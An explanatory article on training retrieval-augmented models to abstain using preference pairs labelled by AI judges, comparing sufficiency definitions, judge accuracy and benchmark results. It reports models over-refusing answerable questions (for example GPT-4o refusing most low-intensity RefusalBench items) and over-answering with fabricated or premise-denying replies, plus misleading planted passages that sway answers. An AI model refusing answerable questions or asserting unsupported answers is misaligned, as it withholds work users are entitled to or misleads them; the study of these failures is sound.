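# Training retrieval-augmented models to abstain with preference pairs labelled by AI judges

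## Why retrieval-augmented models are trained to abstain

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages from a search system. This lets it draw on material outside its training data, such as a company's manuals or this year's visa rules. But when the passages lack the answer, the model often produces one anyway. One remedy is to train the model further on pairs of better and worse responses. A second language model labels which questions the passages can support, and developers use those labels to build the pairs. The first model learns from them to decline or to say what is missing.

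A RAG system has two parts, a retriever and a generator (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026, *LIT-RAGBench*). The developer first cuts the documents into short segments, called chunks. When a user asks a question, the retriever scores each chunk on how well it matches the question in keywords, meaning or both, and returns the few that score highest. The generator, a language model, then receives an instruction, the question and those chunks, and writes the answer. Because the retriever's scores measure closeness of topic, a chunk can score well without containing the fact the user wants.

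Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) give a clear example from the video game Minecraft in *DeclineCraft*. Their search system held the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. They asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki documented the item only from July 2025. The search returned pages listing leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, which were on topic, but none gave the answer. Gemma 4 31B responded that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B responded that no such item exists in the game and so it would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B abstained when given the passages but answered 8 without them.

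A search can also miss an answer that is in the collection. For the 700 answerable questions in the same benchmark, the retriever included the right chunk in its five results 91.0% of the time, so the model received about one question in eleven without it.

Evidence is sufficient if a careful reader could answer the question from the passages. If no careful reader could, the evidence is insufficient and the model should abstain, which means declining to answer because the support is missing. This differs from refusing a harmful request. For many real questions, the passages support only part of the answer. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, describes a student who asks an admissions assistant whether a degree qualifies, what English score the course needs and whether a grade average is high enough. The assistant's material covers only the first two. The right response is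 an uncertainty flag, which gives what the passages support and states what they leave open.

### From retrieval to test

The training process runs in five steps.

1. The developer collects questions and runs the search system on them, so that each question comes with the passages the model would see in use.
2. A judge, meaning a language model in the role of assessor, reads each question with its passages and labels the evidence sufficient or insufficient.
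3. The developer builds preference pairs. Each pair holds two responses to the same question and passages, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For the copper armor question, the chosen response would say that the passages cover four other materials, and the rejected one would be "8 armor points". Where the passages do hold the answer, the marks go the other way: the correct answer is chosen and the abstention rejected. A judge may also rank several candidate responses to decide which two make up the pair.
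4. Preference training adjusts the model's weights so that responses like the chosen ones become more probable relative to the rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this from the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model to score responses.
5. The developer tests the trained model on new questions, some with sufficient evidence and some without.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, give a reason to use a separate judge even though the generator reads the same passages. They tested four methods that inspect an answer after the generator has written it, using questions about fabricated news, whose answers no model could know from training. The methods ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence barely more often than chance (0.503 to 0.520, where chance is 0.5).

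Researchers were scoring abstention before RAG existed. In 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang published SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. R-Tuning (2024) later trained models to acknowledge gaps in their own knowledge, and Trust-Align (2025) used preference pairs to train RAG models to abstain.

### Four outcomes and how to count them

Crossing the state of the evidence with the model's behaviour gives four outcomes.

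| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence | Proper attempt, which may still be wrong | Over-refusal |
| Insufficient evidence | Over-answering | Proper abstention |

Abstention recall measures how often the model abstains when it should. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that were correct.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, 60 with sufficient evidence and 40 without. A model correctly abstains on 24 of the 40 and wrongly abstains on 6 of the 60. Its abstention recall is 24/40, or 60%, and its precision is 24/30, or 80%. It over-answers on 16 of the 40 questions without sufficient evidence (40%) and over-refuses on 6 of the 60 with sufficient evidence (10%). A model that always abstained would have 100% recall and 40% precision, but it would be useless because it would never answer a question.

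Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If the first model were given 600 questions with sufficient evidence instead of 60, and its error rates stayed the same, it would abstain needlessly on 60 of them and its precision would fall to 24/84, or 29%. Precision measured on a test in which half the questions are unanswerable is therefore a poor guide to precision in a service where nearly all of them can be answered.

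The table uses only the passages to decide whether a model should answer, but not everyone does. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the ideal as a correct answer whenever the passages are sufficient in combination with the model's parametric knowledge (what it can answer from training alone). They found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time even when the passages were insufficient. Judged by the passages alone, all of those correct answers would count as over-answering. That is probably right for visa advice, where a remembered rule may be out of date, but it discards good answers to trivia questions.

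### How often recent models over-answer

DeclineCraft, published in October, is again the broadest measurement of 2026, covering 27 models, 300 unanswerable questions and the 700 answerable ones. Across 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, the models acknowledged missing knowledge on an average of 56.4% of the unanswerable questions after one search. Another 13.8% of responses were premise denials like Qwen's. Thakur and colleagues do not count these as abstentions, because a model with an old corpus has no grounds for saying that something does not exist. The remaining responses, roughly three in ten, were attempted answers.

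Scores varied widely between models. Qwen3-Next 80B scored 13.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 71.3%, while Gemma 4 31B, with thinking off, scored 83.3% and still attempted 95.7% of the answerable questions. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with its score, so waiting for a newer model is not an obvious solution.

Abstention got worse when the models could request up to two further rounds of retrieval. The average abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable ones barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). The design does not separate the effect of the extra passages from that of the prompt asking whether the context was enough.

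Retrieval lowered abstention in one study and raised it in another, but the two studies' figures cover different sets of questions. In 2024, Joren and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% and 18.6%. These figures cover all questions, including those that the passages made answerable, where less abstention is desirable. In DeclineCraft, a single search raised average abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. These figures cover only unanswerable questions, so they are the better guide to over-answering.

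None of the 27 models is a flagship of autumn 2026. The closest evidence on those flagships comes from *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test in Arctic science that removes the correct option, whereas a RAG test would remove the evidence. With the correct option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of responses and ChatGPT Astra on 63.0%. Removing it raised Astra's rate by 11.1 percentage points, the largest rise among eight models. The newest models therefore differ greatly in how often they abstain, but much less in how much that rate rises when no option is correct. The study did not test whether the same holds with retrieved passages.

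### What a prompt instruction achieves

Telling a model to abstain is cheaper than training it to, and when evidence is missing, this works better than advocates of training usually admit. Mohammadi added one instruction to answer only from the material and to say where it fell short. The rate of unsupported claims on the parts of questions that the material didn't cover fell from 71% to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 90% to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The pilot has only 30 cases, and its default judge was Claude Haiku 4.5 itself. Under a stronger judge, both models still attached unsupported claims to almost a fifth of the parts that the material did cover, often by overstating it, as when "most programmes require 6.5" became an unqualified requirement of 6.5.

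Instructing models to abstain works better on some than on others, and it can make them abstain on questions they could answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that an instruction alone eliminated unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but also made them abstain on 10% of answerable items. Given the same instruction, GPT-3.5-turbo still answered 38 of 100 questions that came with no context. Itai and colleagues told 15 models from 2024 and 2025 to state when they lacked evidence. On the English questions, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 96.7% of the abstention cases correctly but also abstained on 37.0% of the questions it could have answered; GPT-5's figures were 93.3% and 9.3%. With 114 questions per language, small differences mean little, but the difference in unnecessary abstention is large.

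The most controlled test dates from August 2026. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, took three small models, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and left their weights frozen. He drew 500 questions each from Natural Questions, which are mostly simple factual queries, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. Each question appeared with five passages in four conditions:

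- supportive, with all five slots holding passages that contain the answer;
- degraded, with three such slots and two passages that rank highly in the search but lack the answer;
- missing, with five passages that lack the answer;
- misleading, with one good passage altered to support a wrong answer, among four that lack it.

One misleading passage, for instance, replaced the name of the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer and still read fluently. Only 532 of the 1,000 questions allowed a clean swap, and Setiawan compared the missing and misleading conditions only on those questions.

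He then compared five policies. The baseline prompt instructs the model to use only the context. A second prompt adds a rule to abstain if the context is insufficient, and a third has the model first reason step by step about whether the context is sufficient. The last two policies keep the abstention rule and also have the model answer the question without passages. If the model is confident in this closed-book answer, it abstains under one policy when the answer based on the passages differs, and under the other when a separate model detects that any passage contradicts the closed-book answer.

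| Policy | Answers, missing evidence (worst case) | Answers, misleading evidence | Answers, supportive evidence | Needless abstention, degraded evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 26.7% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Rule to abstain | 1.0% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Reasoning first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Closed-book comparison | 0.5% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Contradiction check | 0.9% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

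The first column of figures gives the highest rate among the six model-dataset pairs, and the other columns give averages. The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from supportive passages under the abstention rule.

When the models had no information to answer from, they almost always abstained once they were given the rule. The output format may have helped, since every response had to fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain", which showed the models that they could abstain even under the baseline prompt. DeclineCraft is harder because its questions are embedded in a player's story, and removing the story raised abstention in all ten models that Thakur and colleagues tested.

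The rule lowered the answer rate on good passages by 12.4 points. Of the answers lost, 45.8% were correct and the rest were wrong.

The rule failed on misleading passages. The models still answered 41.6% of those questions, from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions, and 63% of the answers repeated the planted name. The two double-checking policies cut the rate to about 14% but discarded a large share of correct answers, and neither helps when the model's memory and the altered passage contain the same error. Larger models are also vulnerable to bad passages, although the evidence on them does not measure abstention. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested five systems, including Claude Opus 4.6, and found that passages asserting false claims overturned 25–72% of the answers that clean passages had supported.

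The misleading condition gives no reason to train on sufficiency labels. An altered passage supports a false answer, which the definition of sufficiency in Joren and colleagues expressly allows. A judge applying that definition correctly would label the passage sufficient, and the resulting preference pair would reward the model for answering. Training might improve the trade-off in the rest of the table by reducing over-answering without losing as many good answers.

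Early attempts to train models to abstain have not clearly succeeded. When Joren and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer, the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. In DeclineCraft, Trust-Align 3B abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the corresponding untrained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. However, Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

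## How a judge labels retrieved passages as sufficient or insufficient

The sufficiency label determines which response is preferred in each pair, so a wrong label reverses the preference. When the judge marks adequate passages as insufficient, training rewards the model for abstaining on a question it could have answered, and when the judge marks inadequate passages as sufficient, training rewards an unsupported answer. The error rate depends on the quality of the judge and on how its developers define "sufficient". Even ordinary passages can get different labels under different published definitions.

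### What the judge reads and returns

Besides the question and the passages, some developers give the judge the gold answer, which is the reference answer supplied with a dataset.

Joren and colleagues don't show the judge the gold answer. Their judge is Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the prompt includes a date for the question so that the model can interpret phrases like "this year". The model has to list the smaller questions it needs to answer, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, and then answer each one. It then writes an explanation and returns 1 if the passages are enough to infer the answer, or 0 if they aren't. The prompt includes one worked example, which asks in which year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The passage names the publisher as the British Railways Board and later gives the Board's years of operation as 1963 to 2001, so the correct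 output is 1.

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the gold answer to its judge, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The judge checks whether that answer appears in the passages or follows directly from them, and returns 1 or 0 with a brief explanation.

In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) label the data for Trust-Align without a chat model. A program first searches the passages for the gold answer as a string. If the string is missing, the question counts as unanswerable. If it is present, TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to decide whether one text entails another, checks the passages against the question and the gold answer, and its result overrides the string match.

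### Three definitions and one question

Song and colleagues call a question answerable if some of the passages entail at least one gold claim, which is one of the facts in the reference answer. A question can therefore count as answerable when the passages support only part of its answer, such as one name out of ten in QAMPARI, a dataset whose answers are lists of entities.

Sun and colleagues apply a gold-answer test, under which the passages must contain or directly imply the gold answer.

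Joren and colleagues define a context C as sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C. An answer is plausible if it could answer the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. Nobody has to know A′ in advance, and it may be false.

The judge also follows rules for difficult cases. A reader may combine facts from the passages but may not fill gaps between them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. Contradictory or inconclusive passages are insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" is also insufficient when the question asks which country he lives in, because he could live in Paris, Texas. The passages become sufficient if they add that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

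An example from Song and colleagues is good for comparing the tests. The question is how many state parks Virginia has, and the gold answer is 38. The retrieved passage gives the number of National Park Service units and mentions "38 miles of the iconic Appalachian Trail", but doesn't give the number of state parks. The table starts with this passage, followed by variations of it.

| What the passages state | Gold-claim test | Gold-answer test | Plausible-answer test |
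|---|---|---|---|
| 38 miles of trail, no count of state parks | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| 41 state parks | Insufficient | Insufficient | Sufficient |
| Six state parks opened in 1936, 32 added since, none closed | Insufficient, as there is no "38" to match | Probably sufficient | Sufficient |
| 38 state parks in one passage, 41 in another | Sufficient | Sufficient | Insufficient |
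| 38 state parks, but the question also asks when the first one opened | Sufficient | Unclear | Insufficient |

Only the first passage is real, and only its gold-claim verdict comes from the paper. The other verdicts come from applying each written rule by hand, and a model could return different ones.

On the real passage, only a bare string search gives the wrong result. It matches "38" and would accept the passage without the TRUE check. The three tests start to disagree once the passages give a count. If Virginia has opened three parks since the gold answer was recorded, the passage that gives 41 is right, and labels based on the gold answer would train the model to abstain even though the passage contains the correct answer. If 41 is a mistake, the plausible-answer label would train the model to repeat it. The plausible-answer test seems the better fit for a system meant to report what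 a company's own documents contain.

It also handles the conflicting passages better. Both tests based on the gold answer check only for 38, but a reader who doesn't know the answer can't choose between 38 and 41, and neither can the model in training.

Joren and colleagues include rules on contradiction and ambiguity in their definition of sufficient context, but leave them out of their prompt. They ask the judge only whether the context is enough to infer the answer, so anyone who borrows the method leaves the judge to decide the difficult cases without those rules.

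A judge can also be far stricter than any of these. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), the judge is meant to withhold the label "sufficient" whenever scientific papers conflict or some are irrelevant, however strong the rest of the evidence is. Under that rule, two good passages mixed with three off-topic ones would be insufficient. One judge's accuracy is therefore little guide to the accuracy of another that uses a different definition.

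### How much the test changes the labels

Song and colleagues counted how many of their test questions qualify as answerable when they drop TRUE and rely on string matching. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several short answers, the count rises from 610 to 779 out of 948. On QAMPARI it almost doubles, from 295 to 586 out of 1,000, so TRUE had rejected about half of the questions for which string matching found a gold answer.

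The change also affects how good a trained model appears to be. After Trust-Align training, Llama 3 8B answered 56.4% of the ASQA questions. Its combined score for answering and refusing the right ones was 65.5 with the original labels and 57.6 with string matching alone. The score is lower at the same answer rate because a different set of questions counts as answerable.

String matching works better when the answer appears several times. Setiawan used it to check his degraded passages, and it found a gold answer for all 1,000 questions. In an audit of 200, 96% were rated sufficient or borderline and 4% insufficient. Each question had three matching passages, so there is a fair chance that at least one supports the answer. A single match is much weaker evidence, such as the number 38 appearing once in a page about hiking trails.

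### How well judges agree with people

Joren and colleagues tested five labelling methods on 115 question-passage pairs from four question-answering datasets. People labelled the pairs without seeing gold answers or model responses. The set was meant to be difficult, and many of the insufficient passages contained related information, such as a name from the question. The error counts below were calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

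| Method | Sees gold answer | Accuracy | Insufficient passages accepted (of 53) | Sufficient passages rejected (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one worked example | No | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| FLAMe, 24 billion parameters | No | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
| TRUE | Yes | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
| String match | Yes | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

TRUE rarely labels an insufficient passage as sufficient, but it labels more than a quarter of the sufficient ones as insufficient. Of the 67 passages it marked insufficient, 17 were sufficient according to the human labels. If a developer used TRUE's labels to choose examples for abstention training, about a quarter of those examples would teach the model to decline answerable questions. Gemini with the worked example marked 53 passages insufficient, of which 4 were sufficient.

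TRUE did poorly partly because its definition requires one particular answer, while the human labellers accepted any plausible one. However, Joren and colleagues chose TRUE's cut-off score to maximize its performance on these same 115 items, which inflates its result.

FLAMe, a model trained for assessment tasks, costs less to run than Gemini but reads only short texts. Joren and colleagues therefore split the passages into chunks of 1,600 tokens and accepted the whole set if FLAMe accepted any chunk. This gives FLAMe several chances to accept a set by mistake, and it may miss evidence that is split across two chunks. The FLAMe prompt in their appendix also has the two label descriptions swapped, so "sufficient" is described as "not sufficient". This is probably a misprint, since FLAMe reached 87.8% accuracy, but anyone copying the prompt would need to correct it.

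In a smaller check by Sun and colleagues, three annotators judged 100 sets of question, passages and answer, and the majority decided each label. GPT-4o gave the same label as the majority on 93 sets, and answer matching did so on 76.

A sample of 100 leaves a lot of room for chance. GPT-4o's score of 93 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) of 86% to 97%. Its error rate could therefore plausibly be between 3% and 14%, or roughly 340 to 1,370 mistakes in 10,000 labels. The interval for answer matching is 67% to 83%, which doesn't overlap with GPT-4o's, so we can be confident that GPT-4o is more accurate than matching even though its exact accuracy is uncertain.

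Gemini's 93.0% has an interval of 87% to 96%. Gemini worked without the gold answer and on passages chosen to be difficult, so the two figures of 93% don't show that the judges are equally good.

The intervals account only for sampling error, not for how accuracy might change on other material, and both checks used general-knowledge questions. Sun and colleagues also don't report how often their three annotators agreed. A judge's 93% is close to the best anyone could expect if people disagree on one item in ten, but it leaves clear room for improvement if they almost never disagree.

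### What the gold answer gains and what it hides

The judge's task is easier when it is given the gold answer, because it can look for that answer in the passages instead of working out what would count as one. It can also mark altered passages like Setiawan's as insufficient, because the correct answer is missing from them.

That label, however, depends on information beyond the question and the passages, which are all the trained model is given in use. A fluent false passage looks like a true one, so the model could abstain on it for the right reason only if it had already learned the correct answer or detected some other sign of tampering.

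The gold answer can also hide ambiguity. If a judge is told that Ali lives in France, "Ali lives in Paris" looks like adequate support, but without the answer, the judge has a reason to consider Paris, Texas. Sun and colleagues print only one disagreement between GPT-4o and the human annotators, about the currency of the Bahamas. It is similar in that GPT-4o accepted an inference that the annotators found too indirect. One case can't show that knowing the answer caused this, but it is a reason to test the same judge with and without the answer.

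Errors in the dataset also carry over into the labels. If two people share a name, the gold answer may describe one while the passages describe the other. A judge that relies on the gold answer then labels the passages insufficient, even though they answer the question.

Questions from real users come without gold answers, so a developer who wants to train on them needs a judge that can label passages without one. GPT-4o's 93% gives no direct evidence of how well it would do this. The check by Joren and colleagues is small but more relevant to such data.

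### What models did on each side of the label

Researchers can use these labels to tell whether a model errs because the evidence was missing or because it misread sufficient evidence. Joren and colleagues did this in 2024, first with human labels on a set of difficult questions.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
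| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All five models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient evidence, but each still answered between 15% and 40% of them wrongly. There were only about fifty of these questions, so each one changes a percentage by about two points. When the evidence was sufficient, four of the five models gave more wrong answers than abstentions. Training a model to abstain does not by itself make it better at answering from the passages it is given.

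The results differ on three larger datasets, which Gemini labelled. On Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, GPT-4o answered 83.4% of them correctly with sufficient passages and 61.4% with insufficient ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures were 74.0% and 40.4%. Joren and colleagues attribute most of the correct answers on insufficient passages to information already stored in the models. They also found lucky guesses on yes-or-no and two-option questions, and some labelling errors.

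Labelling errors may matter more than that list suggests. The judge marked 55.4% of the Musique questions as having insufficient context, although they came from the dataset's "answerable" subset and the dataset's creators supply the supporting passages. None of the 115 items in the human check came from Musique. The passages may be insufficient more often than the "answerable" label implies, or the judge may make mistakes when it has to combine several facts. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

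The prompt told the models to use only the search results and to end with "The answer is:", but included no instruction to abstain. The figures are therefore a useful record of how 2024 models behaved by default, but they understate the models' ability to abstain when asked.

Newer results show how much instructions and the kind of evidence matter. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages per question and told it to answer only from the context. The model abstained in all 147 runs, though it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without any context. It also abstained when real search results lacked the answer. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it replied "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them. These results cover only one model, and irrelevant passages are the easiest kind of insufficient evidence to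 recognise.

Itai and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on more difficult kinds of insufficient passages. When the needed fact was missing, many models filled it in with something plausible in context. When passages contradicted each other, Claude Sonnet 4 detected the conflict and abstained every time, while many others relied on one source without checking it against the rest. Most models handled text that broke off too early, unless the question was ambiguous and general knowledge seemed to offer an answer. The failure on contradictions matters when choosing the judge's test, because a judge that looks for the gold answer would label many contradictory passages as sufficient, and training would then reward models for relying on one source.

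### Evidence between the two labels

A binary label cannot represent passages that narrow down an answer without settling it. *CLADE* (2026) criticises Joren and colleagues for labelling all such passages "insufficient". Its experiments compare passages that name the answer, passages that give only the family it belongs to, and passages that give no information about it, to see when a model starts to guess instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no label with a score in future work.

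Some researchers already use finer grades. Mohammadi describes a benchmark by Zhang and Wu (2026) that sorts evidence into five levels. One level is for evidence that only partly supports the answer but still lets a reader infer it. According to Mohammadi, Zhang and Wu found that models answer too often when the evidence conflicts.

Another option is to create the label along with the evidence, without a judge. *SURE-RAG* (2026) starts from HotpotQA questions whose supporting facts are known. It creates partial evidence by removing at least one necessary fact, and harder negative cases by swapping in related text that lacks the required link. A separate label, "refuted", covers evidence that contradicts a proposed answer. The method requires few resources and avoids a judge's mistakes, though the remaining text may sometimes still reveal the answer.

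The judge's 0-or-1 label puts partial evidence under "insufficient" together with entirely irrelevant passages. That is adequate for training a model to decline to answer. To train it to flag uncertainty, the developer also needs to know which part of the question the passages support, and the label doesn't include that information.

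## Whether judges can tell missing evidence from evidence that is hard to interpret

A judge that misses an answer in the passages may report that they don't contain one. This mistake is easy to make because passages can support an answer without stating it. Suppose someone asks when a library closes on Fridays, and the search system returns one of these sets of passages.

| What the passages give | Can a careful reader answer? | Right response |
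|---|---|---|
| The library's address and membership fees | No, the fact is absent | Abstain |
| On Fridays it opens at 9 am and stays open for ten hours | Yes, by inference | Answer 7 pm |
| One passage says the library keeps the café's hours, and another says the café closes at 6 pm on Fridays | Yes, by combining the two | Answer 6 pm |
| On Fridays the reading room closes at 5 pm and the lending desk at 8 pm | Not without knowing which one the person means | Flag: give both times |
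| One undated page says 6 pm on Fridays, and another says 8 pm | No, the sources conflict | Flag: give both times and point out the conflict |
| The library is open 50 hours a week | No, the detail is at the wrong level | Flag: give the weekly total and say that Friday's hours are missing |

The second and third rows contain evidence that is hard to interpret. The second does not include "7 pm", so a judge looking for a stated closing time could mark it as insufficient.

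Ambiguity and conflict don't always prevent an answer. If the person had asked about borrowing a book, the lending desk's hours would answer the question. If one conflicting page were from last week and the other from 2019, a careful reader would trust the newer one.

A wrong "insufficient" label is harder to catch than a wrong "sufficient" one. A judge can support "sufficient" by quoting the lines that give the answer, and a person can check those lines in seconds. "Insufficient" means that no combination of lines gives an answer, so a person has to read all the retrieved text to check it.

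### Six kinds of defect at three intensities

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models could answer and added defects to the question or the passages. It used 100 items from Natural Questions, each with one Wikipedia passage, and 100 from GaRAGe, each with ten passages, of which at most five were relevant. The leading models had answered the original questions correctly, so later failures were probably due to the changes.

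Language models made the changes by following 176 instructions, which fall into six groups:

- **Ambiguity:** a question asks for the bat's weight when the text mentions both a baseball bat and an animal.
- **Contradiction:** one sentence gives revenue as $10 million and another as $12 million.
- **Missing information:** a question asks who the CEO is, and the passage describes only the company's products.
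- **False premise:** a question asks why the Mars division failed, and the passage says the company has no such division.
- **Wrong granularity:** a question asks for the average salary of fifty employees, and the passage gives two salaries.
- **Epistemic mismatch:** a question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the passage gives only their dimensions.

Each kind of defect comes in three intensities. A medium-intensity defect leaves a clear gap, and a high-intensity defect is more severe and often involves a logical paradox. The model should refuse in both cases.

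When the difficulty is low-intensity, the model should still answer, because the passage resolves it. In one example, official records name Paris as the capital of France and a blog names Lyon. In another, the question is whether a lake exceeds 90 square kilometres, and the passage puts its area at about 100 and then gives the surveyed area as 98. These items are a useful test of hard-to-interpret evidence because they show whether a model refuses to answer over minor difficulties.

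DeepSeek-R1, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Nova-Pro wrote the altered items, and all four had to approve an item before it could enter the benchmark. This produced 1,600 single-passage items and 1,506 multi-document items. A human expert checked 180 of each and passed 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the multi-document items. Ambiguity had the lowest pass rate in both sets.

In some of their printed examples, Muhamed and colleagues treat evidence that is hard to interpret as missing, which a judge might also do. One passage reads "The old man the boats", the question is who manned the boats, and the expected response is to refuse because of ambiguity. But the sentence has a sensible reading, in which "man" is the verb and old people crew the boats. Another example asks what the dog did, given the sentence "The dog the cat the rat bit chased ran away." This sentence is hard to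 parse, but it does answer the question, since the dog ran away. Anyone who uses such items to train or test a judge should first remove those that a patient reader could answer.

### How often models refused for the right reason

The experiments ran in June and July 2025. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, allowed common-sense inference and basic arithmetic, and gave them a separate refusal code for each kind of defect. A refusal counted as accurate only if it used the right code.

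Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy on the single-passage items, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% on the multi-document items. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on those, at 47.4%.

Refusing for the wrong reason lowers these scores but wouldn't change a binary sufficiency label, since "ambiguous" and "missing" both count as insufficient. The rates of over-refusal and over-answering are more relevant to such a label. On the single-passage items they were:

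| Model | Over-refusal (low intensity) | Over-answering (medium and high intensity) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude models | 32–42% | about 11% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% |

The two error rates had a correlation of −0.78 across models, so models that refused fewer answerable questions usually answered more unanswerable ones. Models therefore seem to differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they recognise a defect. If the same is true of judges, replacing one judge with another could exchange one kind of label error for the other.

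The multi-document items showed the same trade-off. Nova-Premier answered 53.7% of the unanswerable questions. GPT-4o was far more cautious and attempted only 49 of the answerable ones, compared with Nova-Premier's 357. The relevant passages fully supported 95.9% of GPT-4o's answers. It may have been able to answer many of the questions it refused, or it may have attempted only the easy ones.

The prompt probably caused some of the over-refusal. It described six problems that call for refusal, and in the multi-document version, models had to look for "linguistic problems" before trying to answer. A judge with a simpler instruction might reject fewer good passages.

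The models' explanations often cited missing information when the problem was something else. On the single-passage items, they gave "missing information" in 25% of all responses, although the six categories were about equally common and the prompt had told them to choose this code only if none of the other listed problems applied. They most often misapplied it to cases of ambiguity and wrong granularity. No model correctly identified more than 31.1% of the granularity problems. GPT-4o got 98.2% of the missing-information cases right but scored below 52% on every other category.

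The distinction matters when a developer wants uncertainty flags as well as abstentions. In the salary example, a judge that reports that information is missing could lead the developer to write a chosen response saying that the passages contain no salaries. The passages contain two salaries, and a good flag would state both and explain why they don't establish the average.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of thinking improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point at best, and its answer accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.1%.

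Asking models for their confidence didn't help much either. They chose the highest of five confidence levels for 73–99% of their responses. At that level, Claude 4 Sonnet was right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 40.6%. A developer who wants to send only the doubtful labels to a person, or let the judge abstain on them, would need a better signal than stated confidence.

Muhamed and colleagues also compared two versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models. One had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and the other had SFT followed by DPO. Refusal accuracy was higher with DPO at every model size, and 3.4 times as high at 7 billion parameters. Answer accuracy also improved at every size except 7 billion. The DPO models' refusal accuracy was still low, ranging from 5.1% to 19.3%. They were trained on general-purpose preference pairs, so the comparison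 suggests that preference training can improve refusal but doesn't test pairs that a judge has labelled for sufficiency.

### What the results say about judges

All these figures come from models that were answering questions. A judge may be the same model reading the same passages, so it will probably make some of the same mistakes, but its task is different. The judge used by Joren and colleagues, for example, works through smaller questions before it gives a label, which could help it find an inference that a model missed when it had to answer or refuse at once.

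Muhamed and colleagues did use models in a role closer to judging, by having the four models that wrote the items also check them. The models agreed poorly, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the single-passage items, kappa averaged 0.190 between pairs of models and was lowest between GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, at 0.061. On the multi-document items, the highest value was only 0.230.

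A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the models disagreed on most items. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa can be low even when two checkers agree on most items, if both pass nearly everything. Suppose each passes 90% of the items. By chance, they would both pass 81% and both reject 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 83%, kappa is 0.01/0.18, or about 0.06. Pass rates in this study were high, and Nova-Pro approved so much of the multi-document set that kappa could not be calculated for it. Still, the low values show that when one model rejected an item, another often didn't.

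Besides sufficiency, the checkers had to judge whether the writer had followed the instruction, changed only the intended text, reached the right intensity and produced sound language. Two models could therefore agree that a passage lacked the answer and still disagree about whether it was a good test item. The kappas are a reason to check a judge against people, but they don't estimate how often judges mislabel passages.

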